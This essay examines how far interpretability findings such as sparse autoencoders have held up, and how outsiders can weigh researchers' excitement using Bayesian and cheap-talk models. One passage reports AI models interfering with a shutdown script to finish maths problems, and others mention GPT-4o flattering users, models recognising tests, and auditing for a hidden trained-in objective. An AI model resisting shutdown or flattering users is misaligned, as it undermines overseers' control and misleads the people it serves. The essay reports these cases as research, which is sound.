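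*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAEs help to detect concepts. An ordinary probe learns from all of a model's activity at one point, while an SAE probe learns from a few SAE features. If those features correspond to real concepts, the SAE probe should have an advantage when data are poor, because its input contains fewer irrelevant patterns. The paper tested scarce data, wrong labels, very unequal categories, and test examples that differed from the training examples. SAE probes did not consistently beat the ordinary methods in any of these conditions.

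SAEs had also seemed good at spotting misleading patterns in data and finding badly labelled datasets, but Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results without SAEs in both cases. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that promising results for SAEs "initially tricked" them again and again, and that the advantage disappeared once they worked hard to find a strong baseline. They found this discouraging because they "really wanted SAEs to win". A preliminary post a few months earlier had been substantially more positive, so anyone who read only that post would have been misled, even though the researchers were acting in good faith.

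In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published similar findings on a practical task. They tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that were not in the training data. SAEs did worse than ordinary linear probes, which took little compute and worked very well. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority for the time being.

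Hendrycks and Hiscott describe this as Google DeepMind deprioritising "its work on mechanistic interpretability". Critics can overstate results as easily as enthusiasts can, and this description is a considerable exaggeration. The team was moving away from one method and continued to work on interpretability.

Simpler methods also did well on some of the tasks where SAEs had looked useful. In 2024 researchers used SAE features to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it predicted people's professions, and Casper praised the work as a proof of concept that was not hand-picked. Simply deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to do well on the same task. In an Anthropic exercise, teams searched for a hidden objective that colleagues had trained into a model. SAEs helped, but so did an ordinary search of the training data by meaning. One researcher concluded from such cases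 that the original successes were weaker evidence for SAEs than they had seemed, and that looking inside the model beats a simple alternative on fewer tasks than he had thought.

In nearly all of these tests, the experimenters already knew which concept they were looking for and could collect examples of it. Ordinary probes need such examples, while an SAE can suggest concepts nobody thought to look for. The negative results therefore count heavily against SAEs as everyday detectors but much less against their use for exploration. But Anthropic had hoped to use features for both, and monitoring was one of the main reasons people outside the field were excited.

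### Nanda's change of view

By the time he spoke to Wiblin, Nanda had given up on the field's most ambitious hope, that researchers would fully reverse-engineer AI models. He thought that interpretability would not reliably reveal what a model was thinking by the time companies built human-level systems, and that developers would have to combine several imperfect safeguards. His view of interpretability had gone from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

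He had become more confident that the field would be useful but less hopeful about how useful it could be. He told Wiblin that even a moderately reliable way to find deceptive models would be extremely helpful. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, SAEs were the field's biggest bet and had not met initial expectations.

Exciting early results can be alarming as well as optimistic, and one alarming interpretation that failed explains why Nanda had come to prefer simple methods. Some AI models in an experiment interfered with a script that was supposed to shut them down, which looked like an early sign of self-preservation. Nanda thought it might be real, while his manager expected a boring explanation. A colleague began by reading the model's written reasoning. The model had ten maths problems to do and had concluded that it could not finish them if it was shut down. When the team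 told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more than the task, the resistance disappeared completely. The team ended the project there, without using any interpretability tools.

In December 2025 Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind described a research programme based on this attitude in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They would start with a problem that matters for safety, try the simplest method first, and judge their progress by tasks with measurable outcomes. They had previously put much of their effort into SAEs, and in 2024 they named scaling SAEs to larger models as one of the team's two main goals. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied within days that it was too early to give up on fully understanding neural networks.

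Researchers were still using SAEs in 2026, but with narrower aims. The best case for them is exploration. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) had recommended this use. Anthropic, for example, has used SAEs to see which features became more active as it trained a model. In its September 2025 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, some of the largest increases were in features related to fake or suspicious content, which suggested that the model had become better at recognising artificial tests. Researchers are also still working on steering, as the reply to AxBench shows.

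For monitoring, developers often use simpler tools such as linear probes, which Astral Codex Ten calls a workhorse of the field in a 2026 guide to interpretability methods. The guide's example is Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, in which researchers used a probe to estimate how often the model knew it was being tested. They estimated 8% to 17% of the time, depending on the experiment.

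The blogger who had celebrated the God feature in 2023 later wrote that different teams mapping the same model got different results, and that features that had looked specific turned out to be vague. A feature for God might fire on any awe-inspiring text, or on text with no apparent connection to religion. This outsider's summary is probably too sweeping, since Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet had shown that the method did produce usable features in a commercial model. But few people in the field would now defend the 2023 view that the remaining work was mainly engineering.

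### Results that lasted

Hendrycks and Hiscott make a much stronger claim than Nanda. They write that new interpretability findings have regularly caused excitement, but "none have stood the test of time". Besides saliency maps, BERT neurons and SAEs, their examples include feature visualisations (artificial images that strongly activate a neuron) and a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers spent months identifying the parts of Chinchilla that handled one task, but those parts performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

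Critics of interpretability also have a theoretical reason to expect it to fail. A modern model's parameters fill terabytes of storage, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might fill a paragraph. Such a short explanation must leave out most of the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. This is a good argument that an explanation can't be both brief and complete, but it does not rule out accurate explanations of particular behaviours, just as doctors can explain a particular disease despite the complexity of the human body.

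Christopher Potts, who works on interpretability at Stanford, answered this kind of criticism three months later in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), which lists findings that led to better AI systems. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of visualising an image classifier to build one that was then among the best in the world. The discovery of induction heads influenced the design of several new kinds of language model. Researchers also found that vision models were using some parts of the image as scratch space, and improved the models by giving them separate space for this.

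Other findings have survived attempts to overturn them. Interpretability researchers often assume that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activity, which a linear probe can find. Li and colleagues seemed to have found a counterexample in a model trained on the board game Othello, because linear probes could not read the position of the black and white pieces. Nanda and colleagues later found that the model represented pieces as belonging to the current player or the opponent, which linear probes could read, so it was not a counterexample. The success of linear probes in the comparisons with SAEs also supports the idea that models represent many concepts as directions.

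Some work has been useful to people outside the field. Schut and colleagues (2023) extracted new strategic ideas from AlphaZero, a chess program far stronger than any human, and taught them to four grandmasters, who then did better on related positions. Casper considered it perhaps the most impressive interpretability research until then. The sample was tiny, but grandmasters are among the hardest people to teach anything about chess.

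These examples show that some results have lasted. They do not show that interpretability has made AI safer, and Potts admits that it "has not really come close" to doing so. His example is a version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, that became extremely flattering towards its users. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody learned anything important about the problem by looking inside the model.

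Part of the disagreement is about what counts as interpretability and what counts as success. Potts includes informal analysis of how networks behave, and says all major innovations in AI come from extensive analysis of this kind. Interpretability defined that broadly could hardly fail to be useful. Hendrycks and Hiscott use a standard that much of biology would also fail. They want a method that gives reliable explanations with few exceptions, and they count a finding as a failure when others show it was incomplete.

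Both sides have something at stake. Potts wrote his essay for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised, and he calls interpretability one of his favourite research areas. He had also co-written AxBench, which gave strong evidence against the field's most fashionable method. Hendrycks helped develop representation engineering, a rival approach that studies patterns across many neurons, and the article ends by recommending it. The article lists several of its achievements without applying the same test of time to them.

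### Why these cases give no failure rate

Counting the cases in this record would tell us very little about how often early interpretability results fail, because critics chose most of them for having failed. A critic could write the same article, with five vivid failures, about a field where 10 of 100 prominent findings turned out to be wrong or a field where 90 did. Potts's list of successes has the same problem in the other direction. He could make it very long, as he says, but that would not tell us how many disappointments there were.

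To estimate how often early interpretability results hold up, we need a set of papers chosen without regard to how their results turned out. The study of promising medical discoveries had such a set, because it selected articles for the promises they contained. Someone could do the same for interpretability by taking every paper on the subject from one conference, deciding in advance what would count as success, and checking each paper several years later. Casper's list is closer to this than the others, since he chose his ten items before he knew the outcomes. But the items were predictions about the contents of one paper, so we can't use them to estimate how often findings last.

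The share of retested results that held up is not a reliable estimate for early interpretability results as a whole. Researchers mostly retest famous findings, which are especially prone to the winner's curse, meaning that results selected for being striking tend to be overstated. A retest that overturns a famous finding is also easier to publish than one that confirms it. But many weak papers never become important enough for anyone to check, so untested findings could be better or worse than tested ones.

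Someone would also have to decide what counts as a failure. The measurements in the 2023 SAE paper replicated. Its interpretation, that SAE features are meaningful parts of the model's computation, has held up for some features but looks doubtful for many others. The paper also envisioned people monitoring and steering large models through these features, which has mostly disappointed so far. Depending on how strict the judge is, this could be a failure or a success with some exaggerated hopes. The older cases show a similar pattern, which suggests that early measurements in this field deserve more trust than their discoverers' interpretations. This is only an impression from a few selected cases.

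Even a good estimate of the failure rate would not show that incentives caused the failures. The people who made early saliency maps did not yet have the randomisation test, so a researcher with nothing to gain could easily have made the same mistake. Kantamneni and colleagues wanted SAEs to succeed and at first believed that they had. Their wish may have affected their judgement, or they may not have thought of the right baseline yet, and an outsider could not tell which from the mistake itself.

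Researchers outside Anthropic were also enthusiastic about SAEs. Cunningham and colleagues developed the method in parallel with Bricken's team and reached similar conclusions, as did other researchers who had started earlier. Anthropic's commercial interests cannot explain why people elsewhere were impressed, though they all worked in a small field that rewards exciting results.

Separating the effect of incentives from honest error would require comparing similar claims by teams with different amounts at stake, as Oostrom did with antidepressant trials that had different sponsors. If findings from companies that sell interpretability failed more often than similar findings from universities, that would be evidence of bias. Nobody has made this comparison, and it would be difficult with so few companies and so many kinds of claim. Incentives don't always determine what a team reports, though.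 The Google DeepMind team had based much of its work on SAEs, and it still published the results that led it to change direction.

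## How much should a researcher's excitement change an outsider's mind?

Most people who hear that an interpretability researcher is excited about a result can't check it themselves. They can still treat the excitement as testimony, but its value depends on how often the researcher is just as excited about results that later come to nothing.

### A calculation with invented numbers

If 100 of 1,000 early findings are real advances and the other 900 are false, an outsider who knows nothing else should give any one finding a 10% chance of being real. These numbers, and the others in the example, are invented, because nobody has measured them for interpretability.

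Now suppose a disinterested researcher, who gains nothing either way, is excited by 90% of the real advances and 30% of the false ones. That makes 90 real advances and 270 false ones, so a finding that excites this researcher has a 25% chance of being real. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

odds after the report = odds before the report × P(excited | real) / P(excited | false)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, here 0.9/0.3 = 3. It turns odds of 1 to 9 into odds of 3 to 9, a probability of 25%.

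Incentives could make the researcher excited about 98% of real advances and 60% of false ones. The ratio of these rates falls to about 1.6, so excitement raises the chance that an advance is real from 10% to only about 15%. A third researcher, who is hard to impress, gets excited about half of real advances and 5% of false ones.

| Researcher | Excited by real advances | Excited by false ones | Ratio if excited | Chance it is real | Ratio if not excited | Chance it is real |
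|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 90% | 30% | 3 | 25% | 0.14 | 1.6% |
| Motivated | 98% | 60% | 1.6 | 15% | 0.05 | 0.6% |
| Rarely excited | 50% | 5% | 10 | 53% | 0.53 | 5.5% |

The rarely excited researcher misses half of the real advances, but their excitement is by far the most informative. Kolotilin (2011) found a similar trade-off in a model of persuasion, where the more often a speaker sends positive messages, the less likely each one is to persuade.

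The motivated researcher, who has every reason to praise a finding, would be unmoved by only 2% of real advances, so their indifference is stronger evidence against a finding than a disinterested researcher's. But the outsider has to know that the researcher looked at the finding and was unimpressed, because researchers who say nothing may not have read the paper, or may not want to criticise a friend.

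An outsider often can't tell whether a researcher is disinterested or motivated. If the two are equally likely, the chance that the researcher is excited averages 94% for a real advance and 45% for a false one. Excitement is then about 2.1 times as likely for a real advance as for a false one, and a finding that excites the researcher has a 19% chance of being real.

In this example, incentives make the researcher's excitement weaker evidence for the finding, but it still counts in the finding's favor. Excitement would count against a finding only if false findings excited the researcher more often than real ones did. This could happen with the most spectacular claims, because an error can produce a more dramatic result than the truth would.

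Two people can agree on how strong a researcher's excitement is as evidence and still disagree about the finding. With a likelihood ratio of 3, someone who began at 1% moves to about 3%, while someone who began at 50% moves to 75%. Milgrom (1981) proved in *Good News and Bad News* that one piece of news is more favourable than another for every listener, whatever their prior beliefs, if and only if its likelihood ratio is higher. Sceptics and enthusiasts can therefore agree on which researcher's excitement is stronger evidence.

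The 10% starting figure is the share of real advances among all findings, including those that excited nobody. An outsider might instead start from the share of announced breakthroughs that held up. But the researchers who announced them were presumably excited too, so that share already reflects their excitement, and the outsider shouldn't count it again.

### Cheap talk

A researcher who knows that listeners will act on an announcement may word it accordingly. Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it has no direct cost and listeners can't verify it. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses a hiring example to explain when such statements can be informative. A company that is about to hire Sally wants to give her a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low. If the wrong job would make her miserable, she has no reason to lie, and the company can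 ask her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, because it pays better, the company learns nothing from her answer.

A researcher who advises a teammate on which method to use is in the first situation, since both lose if the method fails. A founder raising money from investors who will never test the product is closer to the second.

Speakers and listeners often share some interests but not all. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a biased speaker can still convey something in this situation, but only in vague terms. Suppose a finding's importance is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and the researcher always wants listeners to believe it is 0.1 higher than it is. The researcher doesn't want them to overrate it by much more than that, perhaps because they will later build on it and be disappointed.

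Exact reports would soon become useless. If listeners subtracted 0.1 from every figure, the researcher would add 0.2, listeners would subtract 0.2, and so on. But the researcher can still report honestly by using two vague words, "modest" for findings below 0.3 and "promising" for the rest. Listeners then assume the average of each range, which is 0.15 for "modest" and 0.65 for "promising". Suppose a finding is worth 0.2 and the researcher wants listeners to believe 0.3. "Modest" puts their estimate 0.15 below that target, while "promising" would put it 0.35 above, so the researcher prefers the honest word.

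The more biased a speaker is, the less informative their talk becomes. In this example, once the researcher wants listeners to overrate findings by 0.25 or more, nothing the researcher says conveys any information. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which the listener loses whatever the speaker gains and talk is useless. Two researchers competing for the same grant are close to this case if the funder asks each about the other's work.

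Under the model, outsiders probably shouldn't read much into small differences in wording. For example, Olah's "very optimistic" was presumably stronger than "interested" would have been, but it didn't stand for a particular probability.

The model also assumes that the speaker knows the truth and chooses words strategically, which would be unfair to many researchers. Suppose a researcher sincerely overrates every finding by 0.1. Listeners who know this can subtract 0.1 to recover the true value, because the researcher believes the higher figure and isn't adjusting it in response to their discounting. An honest bias of known size therefore does less damage than a strategic one. But nobody knows how large an interpretability researcher's bias is, and it probably varies from one finding to the next.

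People also seem to be more honest than the theory predicts. Farrell and Rabin cite a bargaining experiment in which people who could talk to each other reached better outcomes than should have been possible if everyone lied whenever it benefited them. Farrell and Rabin take this as a sign that some people tell the truth even when they have an incentive to lie.

Researchers often address several groups at once. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, show that a second audience can make what a speaker tells the first more or less credible. If colleagues will read an announcement meant for investors, the researcher has to avoid claims the colleagues would ridicule. But a researcher who would admit doubts to colleagues in private may leave them out when investors are also reading. A public statement of excitement could therefore be more or less reliable than a private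 one, depending on which audience the researcher cares about more.

### Evidence that listeners can check

Interpretability papers also contain examples and measurements, which a team can leave out but can't easily falsify if others can repeat the work. Milgrom modeled this with a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but can't misstate them. Buyers assume that anything he withholds is bad news, so he does best to disclose everything.

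A salesman has reason to reveal even a mediocre fact about his product, because buyers may assume something worse if he stays silent. Suppose products have a quality from 1 to 10, and at first only the sellers of the best ones disclose it. Buyers will then assume that a silent seller has a below-average product. A seller with a 7 does better to reveal it than to let buyers assume a 4. Once sellers with a 7 disclose, buyers will think even less of those who stay silent, which gives sellers with a 5 a reason to disclose too. In the end, only sellers with the worst products have nothing to gain from disclosure.

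The argument depends on buyers knowing when a seller is withholding something. As Milgrom points out, buyers in the model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". If an interpretability team says it will compare its method with a probe on ten tasks and reports only six, readers can assume that the other four went badly. But if the team never mentioned the number of tasks, readers can't tell whether any are missing, so the team has much less reason to publish disappointing results.

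Milgrom also considered buyers who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then shows them the most favourable ones, and sensible buyers assume that the rest are no better than the worst fact he showed. So when a post presents five clear features, readers should assume that the features it left out are no clearer than the least clear of the five.

The same five examples can be strong evidence for a method or almost none, depending on how many features the team examined. Suppose that half of all features are clear with a good method and a tenth are clear with a poor one, and that each feature's clarity is independent of the others'. If the team examined ten features, it would find at least five clear ones 62% of the time with the good method and about 0.16% of the time with the poor one. The likelihood ratio is about 380, which is very strong evidence for the good method. If the team examined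 100 features, it would almost certainly find at least five clear ones with either method, and the ratio would be only about 1.02.

Announcements often mix checkable evidence with unverifiable claims. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) begins with a company that is selling shares and shows investors audited accounts, an earnings forecast reviewed by its bankers, and an impressive demonstration of its technology. The investors can rely on an auditor for the accounts, but the company chose what to demonstrate. An interpretability startup's presentation could easily include the same three elements.

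### Statements that cost the speaker something

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk and checkable evidence as "two extremes in a continuum of possibilities". Between them are claims that a speaker could lie about, but only by accepting some drawback, such as the effort of faking the figures or the risk of being caught.

A sacrifice or risk makes a claim more credible only if it is greater for people whose claims are false. The classic example is the economist Michael Spence's theory of education, in which talented workers study longer to show employers that they are talented. This works because less talented workers find studying harder, so it isn't worth their while to study as long. Similarly, a researcher who publicly predicts that a method will beat linear probes by next June risks embarrassment mainly if the method is bad. A polished video costs the same whether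 or not the method works, so it shows only that the team had the money to make one.

Even a large sacrifice is better evidence that someone believes a claim than that the claim is true. A professor who gives up a permanent job to join an interpretability startup is probably sincere, but one who has misread the evidence would make the same sacrifice just as willingly. Such sacrifices therefore help outsiders rule out deliberate exaggeration, but are much less useful for ruling out wishful thinking.

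### How a novice can choose between experts

Outsiders often hear from several researchers who disagree. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can decide which of two experts to believe without becoming an expert. He lists five possible sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree, what others think of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records.

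Novices usually can't judge the arguments directly. Anyone can read the questions and answers in a behavioural test of an AI model and form an opinion, but a claim about which parts of the network compute those answers is much harder to assess. Goldman suggests that a novice can still learn something from how a debate goes. If one researcher answers every objection and the other repeatedly fails to, the first probably knows more. He warns that fluency is a poor guide, because practised debaters can sound better informed than they are.

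According to Goldman, institutions give credentials to people who have mastered the methods and beliefs that the certifiers consider fundamental. A job on a leading interpretability team is good evidence of technical ability, but weaker evidence that the team's whole approach is sound, because the people who did the hiring already believed in it.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best source of evidence. Novices can judge some of these records themselves, because some claims become easy to check later. Few people today can say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that others don't, even if nobody else understands the method.

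Interpretability researchers make few predictions that a novice can check. A claim like "this feature represents deception" may be as hard for a novice to check in ten years as it is today. It is much easier to check "this tool will find the fault in your model", because the model's owner can see whether the fault disappears. A researcher can therefore build a track record more easily on useful tools than on explanations, but success with tools doesn't guarantee that the researcher's explanations are reliable.

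### Why ten colleagues are not ten witnesses

Agreement among experts is very persuasive if each reached the conclusion separately. Suppose ten disinterested researchers, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, judge a finding independently and all are excited. The ratios multiply to 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, and the chance that the finding is real rises from 10% to more than 99.9%. Even ten motivated researchers, each with a ratio of 1.6, would raise the chance to about 94%.

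These figures collapse if the researchers are repeating each other. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. For a claim H and two people X and Y who both accept it, the combined ratio is

P(X accepts | H true) / P(X accepts | H false) × P(Y accepts | X accepts, H true) / P(Y accepts | X accepts, H false)

If Y always copies X, both probabilities in the second fraction are 1, and Y adds no evidence. The same is true if Y copies X 80% of the time, or 40%, as long as Y is no more likely to copy X when the claim is true than when it is false. So if nine people follow one disinterested researcher in this way, the chance that the claim is true stays at 25%, where it was after the researcher spoke.

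Goldman's condition is less strict than complete independence. Y's agreement adds evidence if Y would sometimes have rejected the claim when X was wrong to accept it. Y might have run a separate experiment, or looked hard for faults in X's reasons. Nanda's own test of Anthropic's SAE results added evidence in this way because it could have failed. Someone who shares the announcement online with the word "huge" would probably have done so even if the claim were wrong.

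People can also make the same mistake without copying each other. Suppose every researcher in a field relies on the same score, and this score makes one in five false findings look good to all of them. A false finding would then excite all of them at least a fifth of the time, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/0.2, or 5, however many of them are excited. The chance that the finding is real can't rise above 36%. Asking another hundred researchers who trust the score would make no difference, but asking one who used a different test could change the estimate considerably.

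Shared incentives have a similar effect. Goldman notes that a research community competing for money and recognition might habitually exaggerate its evidence, especially to outsiders, and that novices would find this hard to detect. If every member gains when funders believe the field is advancing, asking more members doesn't remove the bias.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people should treat experts as independent unless they have evidence to the contrary. Goldman disagreed, because two people in the same field have very often learned from the same third person. His objection applies strongly to interpretability, because the field is small and Olah has influenced much of it.

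Counting only the people who speak up is also misleading. In the invented example, if seven researchers judge a finding independently, one motivated researcher who is unimpressed (a ratio of 0.05) slightly outweighs six who are excited (a combined ratio of about 19). An outsider who sees six enthusiastic posts would need to know whether a seventh researcher examined the finding and chose not to post.

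### Is it fair to discount a claim because the speaker gains from it?

Researchers may resent being trusted less because of their funding, particularly if nobody has found a mistake in their work. Goldman argues that a novice is justified in trusting one expert less than another if the novice has excellent evidence that the first is biased, no such evidence about the second, and nothing else to go on. He cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those that drug companies had paid for. Bias need not explain the whole difference, as with other simple comparisons of sponsored research.

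A reader can discount a claim without thinking the speaker is dishonest. The journalist Cornelia Dean, in *Making Sense of Science*, observes that men with prostate cancer often find that surgeons recommend surgery and radiologists recommend radiation. She also notes that nuclear engineers would put themselves out of business by casting doubt on nuclear power, though she doesn't think they lied. A surgeon's preference may come from training and experience as much as from money. Whatever the reason for it, the patient has reason to get a second opinion.

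Whether a speaker gains from a claim matters less than whether they would gain even if it were false. That kind of incentive makes excitement about false findings more common, so it is fair to discount the excitement. This applies to a startup that raises money on a result before anyone tests it, but not to an engineer who will have to rely on a new monitoring tool every day, because the engineer would also be hurt if the tool failed.

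A speaker's motive is no reason to reject an argument that the listener can check. *Argument Screens Off Authority* compares two situations. In the first, a famous geologist and a delinquent teenager each make a surprising claim about rocks without explaining it, and a listener can reasonably believe the geologist far more readily. In the second, two people make surprising claims about physics, and one gives a detailed argument with references while the other makes leaps of faith. Here the listener can compare the arguments, so it matters much less who the speakers are.

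Bricken and colleagues' token counts for their Arabic-script feature would also be the same however much money Anthropic stood to make from them.

But few outsiders can check every step, so a researcher's motives still matter for the steps they take on trust. American courts face a similar problem with expert witnesses. *Avoiding Ipse dixit Mislabeling* quotes a Supreme Court ruling that judges need not admit an opinion connected to the data "only by the ipse dixit of the expert", meaning only because the expert says so. A reader can likewise accept all of an interpretability team's measurements and still discount an outlook that rests only on the team's word.

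Motive also matters for judging what the speaker left out, such as failed experiments. In Milgrom's model, buyers believe everything the salesman says but suspect him of leaving out unfavorable information.

The same reasoning applies to sceptics. Suppose a critic who has built a reputation on doubting the field dismisses 95% of false findings but also 70% of real ones. A dismissal then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.74 and lowers the chance that a finding is real only from 10% to about 8%. If the same critic is impressed, the ratio is 0.3/0.05, or 6, and the chance rises to 40%. Like the motivated enthusiast, the critic is most informative when they go against their own interest. If the enthusiast and the critic both have something to gain, their interests may not help a novice decide which of them to believe.

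People have tried to judge pessimists by their record too. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* discusses how far to defer to Yudkowsky, partly by examining his past arguments. The post's writer later said he would add caveats to one of his examples or drop it, because commenters had shown him a more favourable reading of Yudkowsky's meaning. Broad arguments are much harder to score than eclipse predictions, whichever side the speaker is on.

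### What insiders know

There is a good case for taking excited insiders more seriously than these discounts suggest, because they have often seen work that isn't public. A researcher may know that a method worked on three other models, that a rival team got the same answer last week, or that the code ran correctly the first time a stranger tried it. If that is why the researcher is excited, the excitement is a summary of evidence that outsiders couldn't otherwise get.

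Insiders also know how hard the problem was. Someone who has watched twenty approaches fail over two years can recognise that the twenty-first behaves differently, even before they can explain why. An outsider reading the paper sees one success and may not know how unusual it is.

An insider's knowledge can easily outweigh a bias. An insider with strong incentives might be excited by 98% of real advances but, thanks to private evidence, by only 20% of false ones. Their excitement would then be 4.9 times as likely for a real advance as for a false one, which raises the chance that a finding is real from 10% to about 35%. A disinterested scientist from another field might be excited by 60% of real advances and 50% of false ones, a ratio of 1.2, which raises the chance to only 12%. In this example, the insider's excitement is better evidence despite the incentives. Listening only to people with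 no stake in interpretability would also exclude most of the people who understand it.

Some philosophers go further and say that trust needs no special justification. Tyler Burge, whom Goldman discusses, holds that people are entitled to accept what others tell them unless they have stronger reasons not to. Goldman shows how quickly this entitlement can disappear, though he doesn't try to refute Burge. If you are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed and someone nearby describes the passing traffic, you may reasonably believe them. If you then open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold, it is no longer reasonable to believe them.

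Outsiders rarely find out that an interpretability researcher is excited without good evidence, but they often know that the researcher's salary depends on the field, or that the method has no agreed measure of success. Both are reasons to trust the researcher's excitement less, but not to dismiss it. While the supporting work is private, excitement may be the only sign that it exists. If months pass and nobody publishes the replications or releases the code, it becomes less likely that the researcher had much private evidence, and the excitement should count for less.

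Insiders are probably most useful for comparing results within their field. A surgeon is better placed to compare two operations than to say whether to operate at all. Authors' rankings of their own papers were informative, even though they greatly overestimated the papers' chances of acceptance. So an outsider might learn more by asking an interpretability researcher which of this year's five big results is strongest than by asking whether interpretability is going well.

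### What is the excitement about?

A researcher who says "this is huge" could mean that the question is interesting, that the result is true, that it will lead to a useful tool, or that it will make AI safer. Excitement is better evidence for some of these claims than for others. Treating each finding as either a real advance or a false one, as we have so far, ignores these differences.

A researcher's excitement is excellent evidence that a question is interesting, at least to researchers, because "interesting" largely means that it interests them. Incentives hardly matter here, except that researchers may find a well-funded topic more interesting. A false result can also deserve this excitement if it suggests a good experiment that nobody had thought of.

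The calculations above apply most directly to the separate question of whether the result is true. The researchers who did the work know a lot about its weak points, but they are also the people who most want it to hold up.

Excitement is less reliable as evidence of usefulness, because what interests a researcher can be quite different from what helps a user. Google DeepMind's finding that linear probes, which need little compute, detected harmful requests better than SAEs was useful, but few people would have found a linear probe exciting. People who would use a tool are often better judges of it than its inventors, especially after comparing it with what they already use.

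Interpretability researchers' expertise helps them least in predicting whether a result will make AI safer. That depends on whether companies adopt the method behind it, whether the method still works on more capable models, and whether developers act on what they learn from it. No researcher has a long record of correct predictions about these things.

Each further step between a result and safer AI lowers the chance of success. Suppose that excitement raises the chance that a result is true from 10% to 25%, that half of true results lead to useful tools, and that a fifth of those tools make AI noticeably safer. If the excitement is not evidence about the later steps, the chance that the result makes AI noticeably safer rises from 1% to 2.5%. A funder might rightly think the increase justifies a grant, since safer AI would be worth a great deal. But it would be a serious mistake to conclude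 from the excitement that the result will probably make AI safer.

The progress of a whole field is also harder to judge from excitement, because people tend to measure results against their expectations. A small success may thrill researchers in a field where little has worked for years, while those in a fast-moving field may barely notice a larger one. If interpretability researchers would find something to be excited about even in a bad year, an outsider can learn almost nothing from their excitement this year about how quickly the field is advancing.

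## How much did the October 2026 claim about readable neurons show?

For years, most interpretability researchers believed individual neurons were too muddled to study directly, so they trained SAEs to untangle them. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which his employer Goodfire published on 15 October 2026, argues that this was largely a mistake. He thinks most neurons in modern models have one main job that people can recognise, and that the field misread the evidence to the contrary. Outsiders had to judge the claim largely by other people's reactions, because the essay had not been peer reviewed and Cammarata left much of the detail on language models for a companion paper.

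### The cat and car neuron

The best-known example in the essay is a neuron in InceptionV1, Google's 2014 image-recognition model. The neuron responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, and in 2020 Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues presented it as a textbook case of a neuron that mixes unrelated things. Cammarata later returned to the images that activate it, which he had seen hundreds of times. After a few seconds of asking what single thing they might have in common, he decided it was a V shape. A cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle are both pointed.

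A label invented in a few seconds to fit a familiar set of pictures is weak evidence. This one is more convincing because it also explains responses that have nothing to do with cats or cars. The neuron fires for the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, according to *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a summary by the news aggregator HeadTopics. Hindustan Times reports that it does not fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The dobermann is useful because a neuron that detected animal faces in general should have responded to it.

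The label could still be incomplete. If cats and cars activate the neuron much more strongly than other V shapes do, the V is only part of what it detects. Researchers could test this by showing the network equally sharp Vs on cats, cars and plain backgrounds, along with cats and cars seen from angles that hide the V.

The first version of Cammarata's essay said that this was a V-shape neuron, not a cat and car neuron. HeadTopics reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does detect cats and cars, and that the V is the feature they share. This is a small retreat, since the 2020 description of what the neuron responds to was accurate. The dispute is now about whether the combination is arbitrary, and the pool table and the bullet train support Cammarata's view that it is not.

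### How one neuron comes to cover several things

Cammarata's general explanation for such neurons is what he calls recursive generalisation. A neuron first learns one pattern, then spreads to related patterns as training continues. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the patterns it detects were unrelated.

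He describes another neuron, in a frontier language model, that fired mostly on "pr" but also on some scrambled-looking web addresses and some Bengali text. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. Then he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, and found "pr" words in both. This is good evidence against a mixture if the neuron fired exactly where those letters were encoded, but weaker evidence if the "pr" word was merely somewhere in the passage, since a long enough passage will usually contain one.

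The difficulty with recursive generalisation is that a chain of associations can connect almost anything. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, by Dean Ball of OpenAI, illustrates the idea with an invented neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, among other things. These seem unrelated, but Italy makes them all. Ball argues that a network may group things by a rule that people overlook. But several other countries also make most of the things on his list, and a clever reader could probably find a rule for a random list of the same length. As with any broad label, the test is whether the "Italy" label predicts something new. An Italy neuron should also respond to Vespas and ignore Japanese sports cars.

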